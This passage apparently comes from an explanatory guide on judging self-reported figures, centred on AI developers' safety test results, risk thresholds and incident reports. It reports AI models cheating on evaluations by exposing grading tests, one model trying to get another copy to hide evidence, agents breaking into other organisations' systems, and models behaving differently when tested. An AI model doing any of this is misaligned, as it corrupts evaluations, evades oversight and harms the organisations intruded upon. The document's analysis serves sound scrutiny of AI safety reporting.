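The first remedy is to take the recording, or at least the checking, away from the body being judged. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper audits would cost an extra $400 per plant a year and repeat visits another $180. They valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, but could not rule out that society was no better off, because both this figure and the plants' own costs were too uncertain. Stricter checks can also reduce real effort if people could only reach the target with the help of false entries. Checking fewer cases and punishing offenders more severely would save money, but Duflo and colleagues warn that it also makes bribing the checker easier and more rewarding.

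When a recording rule changes, the monitor should publish figures under both the old and new rules for a period, which means classifying the same cases twice. If this takes three extra minutes per case, a quarter with 25,000 cases requires 1,250 hours of work. A random sample of 1,000 cases would take 50 hours, but might contain too few cases to measure the effect on rare categories. Politicians can quote whichever of the two figures suits them, so the monitor should say beforehand which one it will use to judge performance.

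Publishing a calendar of revisions in advance makes it harder to release a convenient correction just before an election or hold back an awkward one until afterwards. But people may keep using a figure that the statistical office already knows is wrong. The office can make an exception for serious errors if it defines those errors beforehand and publishes an explanation with each unscheduled revision.

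The organisation should log every correction to an individual record, with the old and new entries, the date, the reason and the person responsible. An auditor can then check whether the changes mostly favour the organisation. Keeping the log takes staff time, and an outside auditor who reads it may see personal information. If the monitor treats a long log as a sign of poor work, staff will have a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

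## Judging the safety test results that AI developers publish

An AI developer usually chooses, runs and scores the safety tests of its own model, and then decides which results to publish in the system card, a report released with the model. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and others measure what it tends to do, such as deceive its users.

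A low score on a test of dangerous ability makes a model look safer. But developers also sell their models on ability, so the same company may want a high score in programming and a low one in virology. An investigator has to know which claim the developer uses a score to support before asking whether the score is suspiciously convenient.

### The choices behind one score

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model finds faults in laboratory procedures. Its earlier model o1 had also scored 59 per cent, so o3 appeared to be no better at this work. Such a figure depends on at least eight choices.

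The first two are the test and the version of the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that OpenAI used an early form of the test with slightly different questions. A developer may also have several versions of a model with the same name, and their scores may differ.

The developer then decides whether to test the model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses dangerous questions gets a low score even if it could answer them, and someone who later bypasses the safeguards will get those answers. The result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the ability, with better prompts, extra software tools or more computing time. OpenAI acknowledged in its card that its evaluations gave only a lower bound on what the model could do.

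Test results also depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 65 per cent figure is the relevant one if an attacker can recognise a correct answer, and the 10 per cent figure is if the attacker cannot.

The scoring rule noticeably affected results on the virology test. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is much harder, and later tested both models that way.

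| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement because both models had reached the highest score that format could usefully measure. OpenAI did not necessarily intend this. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out.

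A score also means little without a human comparison. OpenAI reported human experts' scores on the virology test, but Google compared its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart of six tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the virology comparison favoured Gemini because the experts had answered a harder format than Gemini had.

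The last choice is whether to publish the result at all. The o3 card listed the name of the test, the answer format, the scores and the human comparison. It did not include an example question, a margin of error or a full account of how the testers drew out the model's ability, and readers could not tell whether OpenAI had left out other results.

### What reviewers found missing

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, then proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under STREAM, developers should report details including the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the number of runs and the method of grading. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the published report.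 STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet the standard by reporting a poor test thoroughly.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to three cards from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI's card for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

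The three developers left out different things. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card complied fully or partly, so each company could have improved its card by copying the others. No card met the remaining seven, even partly. For instance, no developer gave an example question or explained what combination of results would have led it to a different conclusion about the risk.

These counts involve judgement. Two people scored most of the tests separately, and the companies had a chance to object. But three cards are too few to represent the industry, and they were written before the standard existed, so they could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

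*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 102,000 published scores for 5,816 models, though most had nothing to do with safety. Of 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

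A missing setting makes a score hard to check, but is not evidence that the score is wrong. Comparing results from different organisations would provide better evidence, but 98.2 per cent of model-test pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of 181 groups of scores that allowed a comparison, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold. Differences in settings could explain many of these gaps, and the count does not show whether developers' own scores were more flattering than those from other parties.

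Reporting by the developer alone was much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8 per cent) than for tests of agents (15.1 per cent), which carry out tasks by themselves. This is reassuring about safety tests that anyone can run, but it provides little evidence about private tests that outsiders cannot repeat, such as a 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in the Claude Opus 4 card.

The documentation is often thinner for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the equivalent of a system card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety, many of which warned that the model might produce harmful content but described no test. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues,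 2025) includes a completed standard form for each of three models. The form for one of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, lists no safety evaluation and no outside risk assessment.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the claims with the greatest consequences are the hardest to check. They say that when a developer reports that outside experts found no dangerous increase in what an attacker could do, it almost never publishes the experts' procedure or the reason for its threshold. The position paper gives no count of cards to support "almost never", but it does offer a recent example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and outside bodies including the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, but key sections of the risk assessment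 remained redacted.

Some redactions protect the public, since publishing a full test of bioweapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that qualified reviewers see such material in confidence. If that is impossible, they would let researchers mention the result but not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

### When the model cheats

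The rule for counting a success can change a figure more than any of these omissions can. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives them about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures capability, but evaluators use it to judge risks, such as whether a model could carry out AI research without people.

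METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The table shows METR's estimates under three rules. The last column applies each rule to an invented set of ten runs, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four instances of cheating.

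| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Success rate in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 67% (4 of 6) |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given | 80% (8 of 10) |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating runs assumes the model would have done about as well on them as on the others, although it may cheat mainly on tasks it finds too hard. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get the required result by any means. That may interest someone worried about AI systems breaking into computers, but it is a poor measure of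 skill at the intended task.

All three figures also depend on how well METR detects cheating, because a successful run with undetected cheating counts as legitimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so it did not choose the lowest figure to suit this model. But if it had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, readers would not have known that another rule gave a figure more than 20 times as high. METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust.

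METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. METR could not determine this from the time horizon, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

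### A correction to the calculation

METR's figures have also changed because METR made a mistake. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. On this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and β is the steepness.

Until 3 March 2026 the calculation included a term that penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve gives a longer time horizon for the same success rate on two-hour tasks, because it falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. If a model completes 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, its time horizon is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the steepness of the curve. That is 8 hours if β is 1 and 9.3 hours if β is 0.9.

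In a technical note later that month, METR (2026) explained that removing the term cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. The mistake had tended to make the time horizons of weak models too short, so it had exaggerated the progress from weak models to strong ones.

The note also tests how much other reasonable choices would change the figures. The table shows several of these figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time. The first value comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page about METR's tests.

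| Calculation | Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon |
|---|---|
| As first reported | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 12.0 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Allowing for errors in the human task times | about 7.6 hours |
| Using only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |

Oddly, giving the model a better record on the shortest tasks lowers its time horizon. The model occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy for it, and these failures make the fitted curve of success rate against task length shallower. Without them the curve is steeper, so it falls to 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

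Errors in the human times are likely to be largest for long tasks. When METR (2026) released the current set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The alternative estimates mostly stay within METR's published margins of error, which often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

The correction is easy to check. METR's results page records it with a date, and METR publishes its data and code, so an outsider can calculate the figures with and without the correction.

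One downward revision isn't evidence of bias. Most of the alternatives in the note would also lower the time horizons of recent models, so further revisions could well be downward too, even if everyone involved is honest.

### Variants tested in private

METR's results page also lists three recent models without a time horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR says its capacity is limited and warns readers not to treat the list as complete. Missing results are harder to find when the developer can decide after the test whether to disclose the score.

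*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. It found that a handful of companies could privately test several variants before a release and withdraw scores they did not like. One company tested 27 variants. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* quotes the researchers as identifying that company as Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.

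If all 27 variants had been equally good, chance alone would have put the best score about two standard errors above their true score. According to the article, the version of Meta's Maverick model that reached second place may also have differed slightly from the one available to users, because Meta had optimised it for conversation. Retesting the same version would remove the effect of chance, but not the effect of ranking one version and releasing another.

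The organisers replied that they published a score only for the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main point, since a company could still choose the best of dozens of variants and leave the other scores unpublished. According to The Decoder, the organisers also disputed that testing several variants automatically gives a company an advantage.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any bias from choosing the best variant disappears quickly as new votes come in. LMArena promised to state explicitly that every company may test several variants. If a company tests more than ten at once, LMArena would label its score "provisional" until the released model has received another 2,000 votes.

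How much this helps depends on which votes count. Suppose the chosen variant had 2,000 votes before release and its score was 20 points too high by luck. If the final score weights all votes equally, 2,000 new votes would reduce the expected excess to 10 points, and 18,000 new votes would reduce it to 2. If only the new votes counted, the expected excess would be zero from the start. New votes would not correct for a variant that a company had designed to please voters instead of to be more useful in either case.

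LMArena has recorded changes to its method in a public log since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Policy*. But a log of method changes does not show how many private model variants each company tried.

This dispute concerns rankings of general capability, where companies want high scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Chatbot Arena study in their account of selective reporting, but say only that similar concerns might arise with safety tests in future. For example, a developer could test ten versions of a model for dangerous knowledge and publish only the lowest score. The study does not show that any developer has done this.

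### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A developer can also choose a measure that was likely to improve anyway. In 2024 Ren and colleagues studied this as "safetywashing", or presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety. They combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores, including those for truthfulness and moral judgement, closely tracked the capability score, while others did not.

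Those models are several generations old, so the exact correlations may no longer hold, but the method is still useful. Suppose each additional point of general capability among earlier models was associated with a 0.6-point increase on a safety test. A new model gains 15 points in capability and 10 in safety. The capability gain alone would predict a safety gain of 9 points, leaving 1 point for anything the developer did specifically to make the model safer.

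The other 9 points may still be a benefit. For example, a model that knows more facts may give fewer false answers. But the 9 points are not evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded, and the same increase in ability may make the model more dangerous in other ways.

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite two later studies that found different problems with safety scores. Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) examined attack success rates, the share of attempts in which testers get a model to break its rules. They found that differences between reported rates often came from how researchers measured success rather than from the strength of the attacks. A model with a rate of 5 per cent in one card may therefore be no safer than a model with a rate of 10 per cent in another.

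Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found that some models respond to dangerous requests with answers that look harmful but do not work. Every automatic monitor the researchers tested that judged only a model's output mistook these answers for harmful ones. Such errors would make a model look more dangerous than it was, so a flawed measure does not always favour the developer.

### What no failures in 100 trials can show

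A card may report that a model never produced a forbidden answer. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5 per cent when *p* is 3 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a clean result in 100 trials therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. A rate of 3 per cent would mean 30,000 failures in a million similar requests.

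If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent, a developer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Repeating a question may add little information. If the 100 trials are ten questions asked ten times each, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is about 26 per cent.

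Repeated testing weakens the evidence further. A developer that tests ten versions, each with a failure rate of 3 per cent, has nearly a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result. Measuring ten outcomes in a drug trial similarly raises the chance of a favourable finding. Readers need to know about the other versions to interpret a clean result.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. An attacker can keep trying questions until one gets around the safeguards, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be a poor guide to the risk of an attack. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, as the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded.

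### Incentive, opportunity and distortion

Developers have an incentive to falsify their safety results, since a poor result can delay a product or reduce its sales, and the missing settings and private tests give them the opportunity. None of this establishes that they have done so. To show distortion, someone would have to compare the published figure with the full set of results, or repeat the test and find that the developer's figures consistently err in its favor.

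Among the system cards, the o3 virology score comes closest to being an example of gaming. The retest showed an improvement that the published figures did not, but this is only one case, and OpenAI had disclosed the answer format that probably explained the difference. In the same card, OpenAI said it had replaced the multiple-choice answers in another biology test with open-ended ones, which made that test harder.

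Developers have also disclosed unfavourable findings. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR took this as a good sign, because a company that finds and reports such behaviour would probably notice something worse. It also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

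A developer that gave up a planned release because of its own test results would provide stronger evidence of good faith, since it would lose something by doing so. Even then, the system cards of its released models might give an incomplete picture. If developers hold back the models that do worst, published cards will mostly describe models that passed. Safety tests should keep failing models from being released, but this means readers cannot tell from the cards alone how often models fail, or how many versions a developer tried before one passed.

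## Judging AI developers' risk thresholds and incident reports

AI developers themselves write many of the limits that determine whether their models pass safety tests. A risk threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks without human help, and the precautions the developer promises to take once a model has it. The threshold works as a recording rule, so an investigator starts by comparing the versions in force on different dates.

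If a developer rewords the ability that defines a risk threshold, it may report a model as below the threshold when the old wording would have put it above. Rewording only the precautions doesn't affect whether the model is above the threshold, but it changes what the developer has promised to do.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Later changes are easy to trace in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the table shows three of them.

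| Date | Earlier text | Later text | Nearest model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Full evaluation every three months | Every six months, or sooner after a large increase in computing | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
| 14 May 2025 | Security standard does not cover "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It does not cover any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
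| 24 February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7 days earlier |

The 2024 change affected how often Anthropic had to produce a result. Anthropic's reason was that the three-month interval made staff test often instead of thoroughly. Its notes on the policy (Anthropic, 2026) also list four ways it fell short of the first version, including a set of evaluations finished three days late. In three of the four cases, it responded partly by relaxing or clarifying the rule. A gap of 93 days between tests missed the old deadline but would have met the new one with about 90 days to spare, so compliance before and after the change is not comparable. Outsiders can see this because Anthropic reported its own lapses.

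The change on 14 May 2025 made it easier for Anthropic to say that it met its security standard. Claude Opus 4 was the first released model to which Anthropic applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but saying that it met the standard meant less after the change.

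A rule change shortly before a release can look suspicious by coincidence, because releases are frequent. If a developer releases a model every two months, a change on a random date has a 23 per cent chance (14/60) of falling in the two weeks before a release. Developers may also settle a rule at that point simply because they are about to apply it.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, changed what Anthropic promises to do. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model has strong protections that Anthropic does not yet match. It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It acknowledges that the earlier policy applied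 regardless of what other developers did, and that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. In April it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can check.

### Thresholds that moved

Rewording a threshold can change the result, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had one threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for one that could dramatically speed up progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The July 2026 text has no entry-level threshold. It requires either a model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost,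 or a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. But the policy has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work, which covers part of the same risk.

Anthropic clarified "dramatic acceleration" in April and again in July. The term now requires, among other things, that AI progress runs at twice the rate seen without significant help from AI. Suppose progress used to be 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then weaken, so that it would be 6 points without AI tools, but the tools double this to 12. The observed rate is only 1.2 times the old one, so the model stays below the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend would probably continue instead of accelerating, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Estimating how much of the research AI already does would require comparing 12 with 6 instead.

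The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons changed on 26 May 2026, two weeks before Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. In 2025 the threshold covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons. Since the revision, a model meets it only if it can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold.

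Under the 2025 wording, the answer might well have been different, because helping a team is easier than replacing its leading expert. But Anthropic had already rewritten the whole policy in February, as version 3.0, so the May revision may account for only part of the difference. Anthropic says the revision better matches the danger it has in mind. To find out whether the wording changed the outcome, someone would have to judge the Mythos 5 test results against both texts, as researchers did with hospital readmissions.

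### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Critical cyber capability, first test | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
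| Critical cyber capability, alternative test | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets | The same |
| Response to Critical | No further development unless safeguards lower the risk to "high" | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |

The first change is smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported the end of a promise not to release anything above medium risk. Fortune found experts divided on the change. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a highly capable model if its safeguards had brought the score down to medium. But the old text required staff to produce that score by repeating the same evaluations with the safeguards on. Under the new text, an internal group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.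 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its practical work.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to disclose the change publicly, show that overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer. Like Anthropic's 2026 change, this alters the developer's response while leaving the measured capability the same.

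The new cyber wording makes Critical easier to reach, whereas a suspicious reader would expect it to become harder. "Many" systems is a much lower bar than "all software projects", so a model can now reach Critical with abilities that would have failed the first test in the 2023 version.

### A threshold declared crossed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also used two previously unknown flaws during an internal benchmark. OpenAI says it is reporting those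 two to the software's maintainers, who can independently confirm that they are real.

Declaring the threshold crossed meant that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities, so the result is more believable than a convenient "not crossed". But the declaration also advertised the model's power, so it does not show that OpenAI would report every unwelcome result.

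It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's response kept its promise. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks before resuming smaller runs under stricter controls. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it formally declared Astra Critical on 1 September. Whether it kept the promise depends on whether the duty to halt began on 7 August or 1 September, and on whether its new security requirements count as the safeguards it had to specify.

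OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the revision as a plan, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as in progress. On 1 September OpenAI used the existing thresholds and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* accompanied the launch two days later.

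How a threshold works in practice depends on who applies it as well as on its wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relates a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for such assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Giving up an earlier release for this reason is a sign of good faith.

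### What developers have to report

Laws now require some developers to publish a safety framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic comply through documents other than the ones above. OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California and the European Union, and Anthropic's policy refers to separate compliance documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially changes its legally required framework to publish and justify the change within 30 days. This duty may not cover a threshold that appears only in a voluntary policy.

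The same laws require developers to report serious incidents.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California, imminent danger of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State government | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
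| EU code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU's AI Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers may follow to show compliance, allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

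The definitions of a reportable incident leave much to the developer's judgment. In California, the theft of a model or a loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an agent breaks into another company's computers and reads its files, the developer may therefore not have to report it in California, though the same event could be a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. Two developers with identical incidents could legally file different numbers of reports.

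The public will see little of this directly. California keeps the individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

### Measuring the delay

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. This delay can't be fairly compared with California's 15-day reporting deadline, which runs from discovery and applies only to incidents that meet the state's definition.

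An investigator needs to know when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it, and when it told the people affected. If OpenAI reported the access 84 days after it happened, the delay could reflect a monitoring failure (80 days to notice and four to report) or a disclosure failure (four days to notice and 80 to report). A deadline that starts at discovery limits only the time to report, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly has longer before it must disclose an incident.

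The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began and four days after that disclosure. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests went back to April, so at least 91 days passed between the earliest of them and the announcement. Comparing this figure with the 84 days in the Medicare case does not show which company was slower, because the 84 days end with notice to a government, not to the public.

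### Why the count may rise

A developer that monitors its models more closely will find more incidents, just as police who record crime more thoroughly report more of it. Before August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it then began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI said in November that it monitored its frontier models in most settings, including all internal settings with tools.

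Suppose 100 incidents occur in one year, and monitors cover 30 per cent of the agents' work and catch half the incidents there. The developer counts 15. The next year only 60 incidents occur, but monitors cover 90 per cent of the work and catch 80 per cent of the incidents there. The developer now counts about 43, nearly three times as many as the year before, even though the true number fell by 40 per cent.

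If the developer kept its logs, it can run the new monitor on a sample of the previous year's work to create an overlap like the one for police statistics. It can also plant harmless violations and see how many the monitor catches. Without such checks, a regulator who punishes a rising count gives developers a reason to monitor less. Monitoring less would also save them considerable money, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

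### What happened with self-driving cars

Automated driving has the longest record of mandatory reports. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes if an automated system was on at the time or had been on within the previous 30 seconds. The order covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day.

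An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the reporting deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed car, and set a $1,000 property-damage minimum for reporting minor crashes of self-driving cars. The regulator presented the changes as a way to reduce unnecessary paperwork. They also created a break in the data series, so a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 is not evidence of safer cars unless someone removes the same minor crashes from the earlier figures.

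The number of reports also depends on how well a company can detect crashes. A manufacturer whose cars send it data over a mobile connection learns about crashes that another manufacturer would discover only if a customer complained. The order also does not collect the distance driven, so the counts alone cannot give a crash rate.

Several disputes concern late or incomplete reports. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating Tesla for submitting many reports several months or more after the crash. Tesla said a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. Tesla also asked the regulator to withhold the written descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information, and argued in a lawsuit that publishing them would help its competitors. Without a description, a reader cannot tell whether another driver hit the car at a red light or the car drove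 into a pedestrian.

In October 2023, a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked down, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, so a check for missing crashes would not have caught the omission. The company paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million in 2024, and later a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators.

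California also requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when the technology fails or the human driver has to take over for safety. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported six in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles, compared with about one every 206 miles the year before. Waymo, which had driven much further, reported one about every 13,200 miles. Newspapers ranked Baidu ahead, but because it had only six disengagements, its true rate could have been anywhere from one every 8,300 miles to one every 49,000.

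Waymo said in 2020 that disengagements gave no relevant insight into how well its system drove, and the head of Cruise made a similar argument. Their objection is more credible because both companies had low disengagement rates. A company can lower its rate by testing on quiet roads or by deciding afterwards that a takeover was only precautionary. Tesla reported few or no test miles for years because it classed its system as driver assistance, which the reporting rule does not cover. Safety drivers who know that each takeover counts against the company may also hesitate to take over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

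### What an outside audit could verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the next, they see more of the company's confidential information and assess the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the best that current practice achieves, and the top two not yet feasible.

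Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and what they can establish will depend on auditors' access to internal records. With those records, an auditor could check whether a company tested a model when its policy said it would, whether staff knew a result before they rewrote a threshold, and when they first learned of an incident. The answers would have settled much of the uncertainty about Mythos 5 and the Medicare files. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its policy would not assess whether the threshold was in the right place.

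Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the outcomes were safe. It must get a full outside review of a risk report only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out information that readers need to assess the risk. Anthropic reworded that threshold in July, which also changed when a full review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

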